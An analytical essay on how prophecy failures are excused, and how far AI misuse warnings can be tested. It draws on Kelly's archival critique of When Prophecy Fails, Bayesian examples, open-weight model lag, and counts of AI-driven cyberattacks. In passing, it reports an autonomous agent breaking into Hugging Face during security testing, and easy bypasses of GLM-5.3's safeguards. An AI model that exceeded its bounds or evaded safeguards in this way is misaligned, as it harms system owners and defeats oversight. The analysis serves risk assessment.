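Critics of AI warnings sometimes compare them to predictions of the end of the world. Religious groups have often announced a date for the end and then had to explain why nothing happened, leaving a long record of how people defer a prediction. This record can't show whether a warning about AI is true, but it can show which excuses are common and what happens to the groups that make them. However, psychologists seriously misdescribed the most famous case.

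### Changing the date, the event or the words

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. He read a passage about 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as meaning 2,300 years, and counted from 457 BC. When the time passed, his followers recalculated and finally settled on 22 October 1844. Part of the correction was sound, because there is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so the count should have ended in 1844. But fixing the arithmetic did not make the prediction more reliable, because other parts of it were weaker.

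Miller eventually confessed his error. According to *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985), most of his estimated 50,000 followers did not. Some chose new dates, including one in 1854, but after each failure, fewer people accepted the next date. The group as a whole lost confidence each time, much as Bayes' rule requires, even if those who remained were as certain as ever.

Other Millerites kept the date but reinterpreted what had happened on it. Hiram Edson, who had waited for Christ to return, concluded that on 22 October Christ had instead entered the inner part of a sanctuary in heaven, where he had work to do before coming to earth. Nobody could check this. Edson's explanation became a doctrine of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

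Harold Camping, who ran a Christian radio network in California, made the same move in 2011. He had already suggested that Christ would return in September 1994. He then announced that believers would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011, amid huge earthquakes, and that God would destroy the world on 21 October. When nothing happened in May, Camping said that the judgement had come spiritually and that the October date still stood. This left him with one testable prediction. After that failed too, he told his listeners in March 2012 that he had been wrong and that his prediction had been sinful, and he set no further date.

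The Jehovah's Witnesses changed what they meant by "generation". Their predecessors, the Bible Students, expected God's kingdom to replace human governments in 1914. When it didn't, they came to teach that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in heaven that year. They taught that the visible end would follow soon, because Jesus had said that "this generation" would not pass away before it came. For decades, the Witnesses took this to mean people who were alive in 1914. *How Prophecy Succeeds* cites a May 1984 article in their magazine *The Watchtower* called "1914—The Generation That Will Not Pass Away". This interpretation set a deadline, since a child of ten in 1914 would be 90 in 1994.

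In 1995 the magazine explained that a "generation" had no fixed length. Since 2010 the Witnesses have taught that it includes both believers who saw the events of 1914 and younger believers whose lives overlapped with theirs, which extends the deadline by roughly another lifetime. Popper's rule about definitions requires people to make changes openly and to examine the result afresh as a new theory. The Witnesses met the first requirement by publishing each change, but the second is hard to meet when the new theory can't fail for decades.

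### The story told in *When Prophecy Fails*

For almost 70 years, psychologists and scholars of religion have drawn much of their picture of failed prophecy from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from other planets were sending her messages, which she wrote down. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

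The believers removed all metal from their clothes, practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and waited, but no saucer came. Early the next morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. She suggested telling the newspapers, most of which the group had been turning away.

Festinger and his colleagues concluded that failure had made the believers more eager to win converts. They had predicted this for people who met five conditions:

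1. They hold the belief deeply, and it affects what they do.
2. They have taken some step for it that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute.
4. Events do refute it, and the believers recognise this.
5. They have the support of other believers.

The book's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. Someone who has lost a job over a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by admitting the mistake, but this is painful. Persuading other people is easier, since the belief seems more likely to be true if more people share it. If the book were right, critics could argue that every failed prediction about AI should make its believers more committed and more vocal.

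### What Kelly found in the archive

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with magazines from the time, and concluded that the book's central claims were false.

The group had been seeking converts for months before the date. In spring 1954, Martin wrote down messages telling her to spread the news. Charles Laughead sent announcements to editors. Roundhouse magazine printed two of them, although Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently no recipient had published the first. Martin also told observers that her job until the flood was to gather new followers.

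The psychologists seem to have judged similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots, and the book treats this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had missed an earlier appointment, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the group's new energy for recruiting.

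The group dissolved after the predicted date. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Within two years she told a newspaper that nobody could know when such a disaster would come. She later taught new followers under another name, and they compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which describes the 1954 prediction or promotes the message that called off the flood.

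The researchers also interfered with the group they were studying. Martin treated Riecken, one of the researchers, as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he pressed people to admit it, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave a passionate speech about having given up too much to doubt. After Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, Martin cheered up and began writing the message about the flood. The speech and the message, two of the best pieces of evidence for the researchers' theory, were therefore both responses to Riecken.

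Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens, and she and a colleague helped deflect a child welfare investigation of the Laughead family. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group. In a group that small, people who pretended to believe could easily have kept others believing longer.

### Objections to Kelly

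The evidence is strongest for the early recruiting and the interference, which the researchers' own notes document. It is harder to know what the members believed afterwards, and Kelly relies partly on their silence about the prophecy in later writings. He found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. He counts Charles Laughead's remark that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted" as backtracking, but it is also a reinterpretation like Edson's and Camping's, which replaces a visible event with an invisible one. Kelly also accuses the researchers of deliberately misleading their readers. The researchers clearly left out a great deal, but omitting their own interference doesn't prove that they knew their conclusion was wrong.

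Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focused too narrowly on recruiting and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief despite the failed prophecy. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already criticized scholars across the field for reducing the test of Festinger's work to whether believers recruit. Kelly's answer is that only belief in Martin's own prophecy counts, which is fair as a test of the book. But in May 1955 the Laugheads and their daughter were waiting for another flying saucer, on the word of a different psychic. They had abandoned the prediction but kept the worldview that made the next one believable. People can do the same with AI if they drop a failed forecast without asking whether the reasoning behind it was also wrong.

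Psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the wider theory in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to a critical New Yorker article. They argue that Festinger never predicted that belief would always intensify after a failure, or that it would stay stronger. They point to thousands of other experiments. In one, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later expressed stronger belief in his divinity. The effect may well be real under some conditions, but Martin's group can no longer be cited as proof of it.

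Thompson and Oskamp (1974), in *Difficulties in Replicating the Proselyting Effect in Doomsday Groups*, tried to test the claim about recruiting on another doomsday group but couldn't clearly establish whether the group met the five conditions. They concluded that the conditions were so numerous and loosely defined that a convincing negative result was unlikely, which made the claim "a prophecy which cannot fail". A psychologist can answer any failed replication by saying that one condition was missing. Festinger's theory describes how people protect failed predictions, and auxiliary assumptions that nobody could check protected the theory in much the same way.

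### Whether groups usually survive

Even scholars who doubted the claim about recruiting mostly accepted that groups survive a failed prophecy. Melton argued that such failures tend to strengthen religious groups, because a prediction is only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships. He thought groups usually reinterpret the visible event as an invisible one, which makes the prediction unfalsifiable and requires them to admit only a small misunderstanding. Lorne Dawson reviewed the literature in 1999 and found mixed results, but he concluded that Festinger and his colleagues were right that "many groups will survive the failure of prophecy" (quoted in Aphelis' *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*).

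Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, finds instead that groups most often dissolve after a failed prophecy, and that scholars have missed this because of survivorship bias, since a group that still exists is much easier to study than one that broke up within weeks. For example, suppose 100 groups make failed prophecies and only 20 survive. If scholars hear about 18 of the survivors but only eight of the 80 that dissolved, they will estimate a survival rate of 69% (18 of 26) when the true rate is 20%.

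Kelly also disputes the cases themselves. He writes in his archival study that Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Of the five cases he says Melton used, two groups disintegrated immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source acknowledged it was defunct.

Melton and Kelly disagree partly about what has to survive a failed prophecy. Melton was right to note in 1985 that Martin was still a significant leader among people who believed they were in contact with aliens, and Kelly is right that the group around Martin had gone and that she no longer taught the prophecy. They also describe a Pentecostal group differently. About 135 of its members spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Kelly says the failure produced neither lasting conviction nor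 recruiting, whereas Melton reports that the members came out saying their faith was stronger and decided that God had been testing them. On Melton's account, the case counts against Festinger's claim about recruiting but not against the idea that groups survive failed prophecies.

Kelly makes the stronger case about how often groups survive, because Melton started from groups that researchers had already noticed. The Adventists and the Witnesses show that a few can still grow very large. Kelly finds that groups do better after a failed prophecy if it was based on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than a leader's private revelations. Believers can then blame the person who did the calculation and keep their trust in the text. Someone whose AI forecast fails can likewise blame the extrapolation and keep trusting the trend, which makes the warning more likely to last whether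 or not it is true.

The type of excuse matters too. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, announced in 1814 that she would give birth to a holy child at the age of 64. She died without having a baby. Her follower George Turner said that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. Nobody could test this, but Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820, and he lost his credibility when it didn't. John Wroe took over much of the movement by teaching that the return would come after an indefinite period of testing. Melton's account suggests that leaders who set a new date eventually lose their followers to leaders who don't, so the deferrals that last longest are likely to be the hardest to test.

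The same selection may affect warnings about AI. Amodei gave a date in his 2023 warning but only "sooner or later" in 2026. Dishonesty isn't needed to explain the change, because dated warnings get tested and discarded while undated ones keep being repeated. Survivorship bias can also mislead critics. OpenAI dropped its misuse warning about GPT-2 within months, but people who look only at the warnings still being repeated will conclude that nobody ever drops one.

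### How far AI misuse warnings resemble prophecies

The comparison with prophecy is an argument by analogy. Its premises are that people who warn about AI misuse move their dates and change the meaning of their terms, that no measurable cause of the harm is growing, and that outsiders can neither test the claim nor see how it has changed. If all this were true, we would have little reason to take the next warning more seriously than Miller's next date.

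The premise about dates is partly true, since OpenAI repeated its phrase "on the cusp" and experts were still using Amodei's two-to-three-year window after it had closed. However, most of these warnings were about what models would be able to do, and a model can approach an ability gradually, while a prophecy about a date can't be partly fulfilled. Most authors also hedged with phrases like "substantial risk", which made them much harder to prove wrong than Camping, who named a day and said what would happen on it.

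People have also changed their terms, most clearly in disputes over what counts as uplift and in the wording of capability thresholds. The closest parallel to the Witnesses' "generation" is a threshold that keeps its name while its definition changes. But some changes made thresholds easier to test, which lets a prediction fail sooner, so they were probably not meant to protect it.

The analogy is much weaker for causes. Nothing measurable in September 1844 showed Christ's return getting closer, whereas AI models' scores on biology tests have risen steeply since 2023. When a cause is growing, the danger can rise for a while even as uneventful years count against the warning. But pointing to something that grows is not enough. The Witnesses have long cited wars, famines and earthquakes since 1914 as signs of the end, and some of those can be counted too. AI differs because we can explain how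 better advice might help someone in a laboratory and then test whether it does. The Active Site trial found no significant effect, so the connection between rising test scores and harm remains uncertain.

Outsiders can therefore test misuse warnings, and their results have led some forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk. No laboratory experiment could have tested what Edson's followers believed about the sanctuary in heaven. But Martin's group had outside observers too, and those observers had a theory to prove and many opportunities to influence the result. Many people who test AI for dangerous abilities were already worried about those abilities, so they could face similar pressures. The Active Site researchers therefore had good reason to take precautions against bias.

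The premise about hidden revisions also fails, because AI developers publish new versions of their policies and readers can compare the wording. Readers of *The Watchtower* could likewise compare its changing explanations of "generation". Publishing a revision lets others see that a claim has changed, but doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the new version.

On balance, the comparison fairly criticizes how some people defend their warnings, but it is weak evidence about whether AI misuse is dangerous. Miller's method would have been unreliable even if he had never changed a date, and people can make bad excuses for an accurate threat model.

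### Recurring technological apocalypses

Critics can also draw the comparison from secular predictions. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor lists the threats that people have expected to destroy civilisation since the First World War: bombers, then nuclear fallout, overpopulation, resource exhaustion, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

He describes a common pattern in which intellectuals first identify something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then make a vivid public case that it could happen within a decade or two, using weaker arguments but stating their caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. The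 careful intellectuals "are never publicly proven wrong", because they spoke only of possible scenarios. Amodei's testimony closely matches this pattern, since it lost its condition about guardrails as others repeated it.

Landau-Taylor's best criticism is that people jump from "possible in principle" to "soon" without arguing for "soon". It applies to anyone who cites rising test scores to warn that an attack using AI is imminent, without saying which missing step AI will supply.

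The list of failures is less convincing as evidence because it mixes different kinds of claim. Nuclear winter is a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war, and no such war has happened, so the absence of a nuclear winter is no evidence either way. Palladium also cites smoke from oil fires and wildfires as evidence against the models, which is a better objection, though climate scientists still publish models that predict mass famine. On pollution, the essay itself explains that wealthy countries required cleaner technology in the 1970s. If they did so partly because of the warnings, then the warnings helped prevent the harm.

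In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do more than anything else to bring this about. Within 13 years, bombers had destroyed large parts of many cities and killed hundreds of thousands of people, but civilisation survived. Baldwin foresaw what the technology could do but overestimated the scale of the destruction. A critic who counts his prediction as just another failed apocalypse overlooks a great deal of harm.

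Most misuse warnings are about attacks that would kill thousands or millions of people rather than end civilisation, so the survival of civilisation so far is weak evidence against an attack of that size. Landau-Taylor mentions engineered pandemics only in passing, as a fear that never caught on with the public, and he accepts that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. The pattern he describes can explain why an audience is ready to believe a warning, but to use it as a base rate, he would also need to count the warnings that came true.

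### A terrorism forecast and a pandemic warning

Two warnings from public health and security are closer to warnings about AI misuse than any religious prophecy is. The first is *World at Risk*, the December 2008 report of a US congressional commission on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. The commission concluded that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, a terrorist attack with such a weapon was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

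This forecast was much better than most warnings about AI because it named an event, a date and a rough probability. By the end of 2013, no terrorist had carried out the kind of nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack that the commission had in mind. The commission plainly did not mean pressure-cooker bombs like those used at the Boston Marathon that year, but someone could have tried to save the forecast by counting them. US law classes ordinary bombs as weapons of mass destruction, and prosecutors used that law in 2013 to charge one of the marathon bombers.

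The condition is a more serious defence, as with Amodei's guardrails, because the world may have acted. But in January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. The commission therefore couldn't easily claim afterwards that decisive action had prevented an attack without pointing to major improvements after that grade.

One failure at these odds should not have destroyed trust in the commission. Suppose a reader began with equal confidence in the commission, taken as saying 50%, and in a sceptic who said 5%. The quiet five years should have lowered the reader's confidence in the commission to 34%. Two more such forecasts, each followed by a quiet period, would have lowered it to 13%. Bergen's later view that the fears of those years were hype may be right, but it needs more support than this one miss.

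In 2005 health officials feared that bird flu would start to spread easily between people and kill millions, but it didn't. In 2009 a new swine flu did spread around the world, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. The British government prepared for up to 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and an official review later counted 457. Politicians in the Council of Europe accused the WHO of spreading unjustified fear.

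Critics also accused the WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic. Until May 2009, a page on its website had described a pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. The WHO removed those words weeks before it declared a pandemic, and it replied to critics that severity had never been part of its formal definition. The edit looked as if the WHO had moved the threshold, and it damaged trust, but it had no bearing on whether a severe pandemic would come.

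In September 2019, *A World at Risk*, a report by an international panel of experts, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 began to spread within months, and the WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

The earlier warnings were only partly right, since many were about influenza and COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus. But experts had not widened the warning after the event to make it fit. Another coronavirus had caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, and the WHO's 2018 list of priority diseases included both SARS and "Disease X", meaning a serious disease that nobody had yet identified.

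People who mocked the pandemic warnings after 2009 made a mistake about probability. Influenza pandemics had begun in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so those giving the warnings did not need to show that pandemics were possible. The pandemics began about 30 years apart on average, and at that rate any given decade has roughly a 71% chance of passing without one. A quiet decade was therefore likely even if the warnings were right, and a mild pandemic was little evidence of how severe the next would be.

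AI misuse warnings have no such record behind them, so there is no average interval for judging whether a quiet decade is normal. In this respect they resemble the 2008 forecast more than the pandemic warnings. Unlike in either of those cases, researchers can measure part of the supposed cause while they wait, by testing how much each new model helps with misuse. The commission could not run a trial to find out how close a terrorist group was to a working weapon.

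We can't estimate how often secular warnings come true from two cases chosen with hindsight. But people had much the same reasons to laugh at both, so ridicule is a poor guide to which warnings will come true. In 2009 the US government gave out tens of millions of masks from its emergency stockpile, and it had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. Tight budgets probably explain this better than mockery does, but it is hard to get funding for a danger that people remember as a false alarm.

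## Telling legitimate updating from immunization

Someone who explains a failed prediction may be learning from it or protecting a claim from it, and the explanation can sound the same either way. Outsiders can check dates, wording and stated probabilities, but not intentions.

### Six tests

1. Did the person name the condition before the result? It is risky to say in advance that harm will come only once models can do a particular thing, because models may soon do it. After a quiet year, anyone can find a condition that was missing.
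2. Can others check the excuse independently? If the only sign that models were too weak is that nobody attacked, the reasoning is circular.
3. Did confidence fall? Someone who expected an event and didn't see it should become less sure, by an amount that depends on how strongly they expected it.
4. Did the key terms keep their meaning? In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier than those without it, but not significantly more often. Someone who predicted more successes and now says they meant faster work is making a new prediction.
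5. Would the person have accepted the opposite result as support? If so, the actual result has to count against them.
6. Is there a result that would end the claim? The author needn't name a single event, but should be able to describe a series of findings after which they would stop repeating the claim.

None of this shows whether a warning is true.

### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five replies to awkward results. Two are replies to the lack of significant uplift in the wet-lab trial. Anthropic's threshold and the tacit-knowledge argument are replies to the models' high test scores. Harold Camping's is a reply to the uneventful passing of 21 May 2011.

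| Test | "The models were outdated" | "Experts will benefit first" | Anthropic's upper biological threshold, May 2026 | "Tacit knowledge is the real barrier" | Camping's "spiritual" judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition named first? | Partly | Yes | Only just | Yes | No |
| Excuse checkable? | Yes | Yes, but hard to do | Partly | Yes | No |
| Confidence fell? | Yes, among forecasters | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
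| Terms kept their meaning? | Yes | Partly | No, but the change was public | Mostly | No |
| Opposite result accepted as support? | Yes | Probably | Yes | By some sceptics | Yes |
| Result that would end it? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, under the current wording | Partly | Yes |

Counting the yes answers would be a mistake. Camping would have taken a huge earthquake on 21 May as proof, but when none came he stayed confident and said the judgement had happened where nobody could observe it. That is clearly immunization. But he also kept his October date, which could show the claim to be false, and he eventually accepted the result. In that one respect he did better than most people who warn about AI misuse and most sceptics.

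The "outdated models" reply is harder to judge. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 AI, and the later reanalysis found consequential mistakes that newer models no longer make. But anyone who shared the median forecast of 27% success with those same models can't now say that the models were obviously too old.

The people who made forecasts about the trial updated legitimately. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. They forecast a 7% success rate for a repeat with 2026 models, barely above the rate without AI in 2025, so they expect almost no uplift from those models. They expect only 11% to succeed in 2030. People who call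 the trial outdated usually mean that newer models would help much more than that, so they should say how far above 7% they expect the result to be.

METR gives two other reasons why trials might underestimate AI. Participants may be slow to learn how to use it, and outsiders may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Both are plausible and testable. But someone who waits for the result before picking one of the three excuses can discount almost any disappointing trial.

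The reply about experts does better on timing, because researchers were studying experts before the novice trial. It also has independent support. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let expert users test and refine far more biological designs than before, although more designs on a computer don't necessarily mean more success in a laboratory. But the reply is hard to check. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder than trials with novices, since experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight. A long wait for such a trial would therefore not be a sign of evasion, but it would be evasive to use the concern about experts to avoid lowering an estimate about novices.

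In the threshold case, the claim at risk is Anthropic's reassurance that its models are still below the upper level. Anthropic changed the wording shortly before it reached its verdict on Claude Mythos 5, so the case only just passes on timing. Anthropic admitted that this verdict was less clear than earlier ones, which counts as a fall in confidence, and its precautionary step in 2025 suggests that it would accept an unwelcome result. But because Anthropic can rewrite the level, it can also change which result would disprove its claim.

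Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley set out the tacit-knowledge argument long before chatbots, and her broad definition of tacit knowledge hasn't changed since. It is harder to defend sceptics who dismissed the high scores on the virology test but would have welcomed a low one as evidence for their view.

### The double exit

When an attack does not happen, the people who warned of it can say that models were not capable enough, or that models were capable but safeguards stopped the attackers. Either explanation can be true, but a person who is free to use both can explain any quiet period.

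Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, there is a 50% chance that models can already enable an attack this year. If they can, an attack will follow unless safeguards prevent it, which they do 90% of the time. The chance of a quiet year, if the warning is right, is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

With the safeguards, a quiet year lowers belief in the warning only to 48.7%. Without them, the chance of a quiet year would be 50%, and belief would fall to 33.3%.

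The smaller drop is correct if those numbers are correct. But people rarely give any numbers, so after each quiet year they can decide that the models were weaker, or the safeguards stronger, than they had implied. They can also switch between these excuses without noticing that they conflict. Someone who credits the safeguards implies that the model would have been dangerous without them, so they can't also say that the same model was too weak to help the same people.

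### What open-weight models can separate

Open-weight models make it possible to tell the two excuses apart, because they reach a given ability later than closed models and their safeguards don't last. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are public, its developers can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. An ability therefore passes through three periods.

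| Which models have the ability | Which excuse can explain a quiet period |
|---|---|
| None | "Not yet" |
| Only closed models | "Safeguards worked" |
| Open-weight models as well | Neither |

In the last period, a defender of the warning needs another explanation, such as a shortage of attackers, good police work or luck.

The length of the middle period depends on the ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the research group Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity in October 2026. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

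Other estimates of the lag differ somewhat. In July, AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. It was four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The long simulations are closer to what a real attacker has to do, but AISI had fewer of them. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months as of May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a lag of 93 days for the leading open-weight model on 3 December.

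Nobody appears to have measured the lag for practical help with biology, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cybersecurity results. The nearest evidence is a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks and refused none of the potentially dangerous tasks.

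If the lag in biology is anywhere near these figures, open-weight models had caught up with the mid-2025 closed models by about spring 2026, and safeguards can no longer explain why no attacks have used help at that level. "Not yet" can still explain it, at least for novices, because the wet-lab trial tested models of that level with their safety classifiers off and found no significant uplift.

No published wet-lab trial has tested the models of late 2026, so either excuse could be right. But if open-weight models lag closed models by three to seven months, they would reach the abilities that closed models had in October 2026 between January and May 2027. Someone who believes that safeguards are preventing attacks now should therefore predict more serious attempts after those dates, and say how long they would wait for them.

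### Why the comparison is slow

Even with a capable open-weight model available, a quiet year may be only weak evidence against the warning, because few people want to carry out a biological attack. Suppose everyone agrees that the model is capable, that it has no safeguards, and that the warning implies a 5% chance of an attack each year. A quiet year then lowers belief in the warning from 50% to 48.7%, the same as in the example with both excuses available. Ruling out the excuses makes the reasoning more honest, but the update stays small because the warning already implied a 95% chance of a quiet year.

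Attempts are better to watch than successful attacks because they are more frequent, but they may still be too rare to provide much evidence. Luca Righetti estimates that about 0.017 people a year who are able to make a virus would try to do so without AI. With a system that could coach them through the work, he estimates about 0.19 a year, or about one person every five years. Someone who initially gave each rate a 50% chance of being right would still give the higher one about a 37% chance after three years without a publicly known attempt. This assumes that the authorities detect every attempt and make it public. If the public heard about only half of them, the chance would be about 44%.

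Detection is also likely to get worse. Anthropic found its five cases of worrying biological research because the researchers were using its own computers. Nobody has a similar record of what people do with open-weight models they run privately. Once those models are capable enough that safeguards can't explain an absence of misuse, one of the best ways of detecting attempts will be gone too. For biology, trials with safeguards off will probably remain more informative than waiting, even after open-weight models catch up.

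### Cyberattacks

Hacking is a useful contrast because the predicted misuse eventually happened. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of cyberattacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that attackers used AI. In 2024, AI helped the attackers in 27 reported cases but carried out none of the attack work itself. At that time, it was fair to say that AI systems were not yet hacking.

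In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its coding tool, Claude Code. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) says that the group had about 30 targets and that AI automated 80–90% of the operation. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) says that the attackers broke into a small number of the targets.

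More cases followed in 2026. In August, researchers found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In November, Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto notes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) that the hackers' tools worked fast but left obvious traces.

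In July, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) explains that this happened during OpenAI's security testing. This famous incident is strong evidence of what AI can do, but it doesn't belong on this list because no attacker was misusing the agent.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI did attack work |
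|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The tracker counts reports, so part of the increase may come from companies looking harder and publishing more. It lists 146 of its 289 cases since 2023 as confirmed. Still, several organisations have independently documented AI's shift from helping hackers to doing the hacking, and that shift is too large to dismiss easily.

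Safeguards are also becoming a weaker explanation here. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because it expected other models to gain the same hacking ability. By September, they wrote, such models "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing model, so it has an interest in this comparison, but government agencies had reached a similar view of the general problem. Uren (2026) describes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. He takes it to mean that the agencies no longer think these abilities can be kept from malicious users.

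This record shows that a "not yet" explanation can be true and can end, so a critic can't dismiss a warning merely because people have deferred it. It is much weaker evidence that biological attacks will follow. Hackers can do all their work on computers, where AI can do it for them, but someone making a pathogen still has to handle physical materials. There are also many hackers, and many of them can try again the same day after a failure. A single case from such a different field is little evidence of how often deferred warnings come true.

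The cyber record gives people who expect capability to lead to harm a reason for caution. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) saw little evidence in September that attackers were routinely using AI to find unknown software flaws. His best guess was that they didn't need to, because flaws that were years old still worked. Would-be terrorists might likewise ignore a capable AI because guns and bombs are easier to use. That would explain a period without AI-assisted attacks without appealing to "not yet" or safeguards, but it wouldn't support the warning about AI misuse, which assumed that attackers were waiting for knowledge they lacked.

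### When the tests conflict

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. As evidence, he pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that little seemed to have changed in the month or so since its release. He called the warnings of severe harm a falsifiable prediction and thought they would probably prove wrong. A rush of critical software flaws followed, and people named it "Black October".

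Lambert returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by it but admitted being nervous about it, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted a new period of instability. He also wrote that he should have been more specific about "fine". The word now covered an expensive, forced change in how the software industry works, although he thought it still suited people who had expected trouble.

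Lambert therefore passes the test on confidence, which suggests he is updating honestly, but fails the one on terms, because he stretched the meaning of "fine" to fit the news. His original post also made a more precise claim, that a leak would look more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk". The tracker's count roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025. At the pace up to mid-November, it will reach about 200 for 2026, or two and a half times the 2025 figure. That growth shows no sudden jump, though the count treats small and large attacks alike and GLM-5.3 was available for only part of the year. The precise claim has survived so far without a new definition of "fine", so the change of wording matters less here than the admission of doubt.

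A different weakness in his argument is that he judged what an April leak would have done by what happened in the autumn, after defenders had had months to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 also scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are therefore a poor test of an April leak.

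The same facts give Lambert's opponents a new excuse. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Someone defending that statement can now say that the warning prevented the disaster by prompting people to fix their software. Researchers could check this by counting how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit had been fixed in time. But no one can settle whether there would have been a "disaster" until Wiblin or his defenders say how much damage would count as one.

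### Whether strict tests favour vagueness

These tests could make honest people look worse than evasive ones. The forecasters who predicted the wet-lab trial's results gave numbers, so everyone can see how wrong they were. Dario Amodei's "sooner or later" gives no date, so nobody can show that he missed one. Similarly, Anthropic publishes each version of its policy, so critics can compare the wording, while a developer with no policy leaves them nothing to compare.

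The objection would be decisive if a vague claim passed the tests, but it doesn't. "Sooner or later" names no condition and no result that would end it, and it gives no probability that could fall. A missing answer should count as a failure. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, shows why. For a single forecast it is

(forecast − outcome)²

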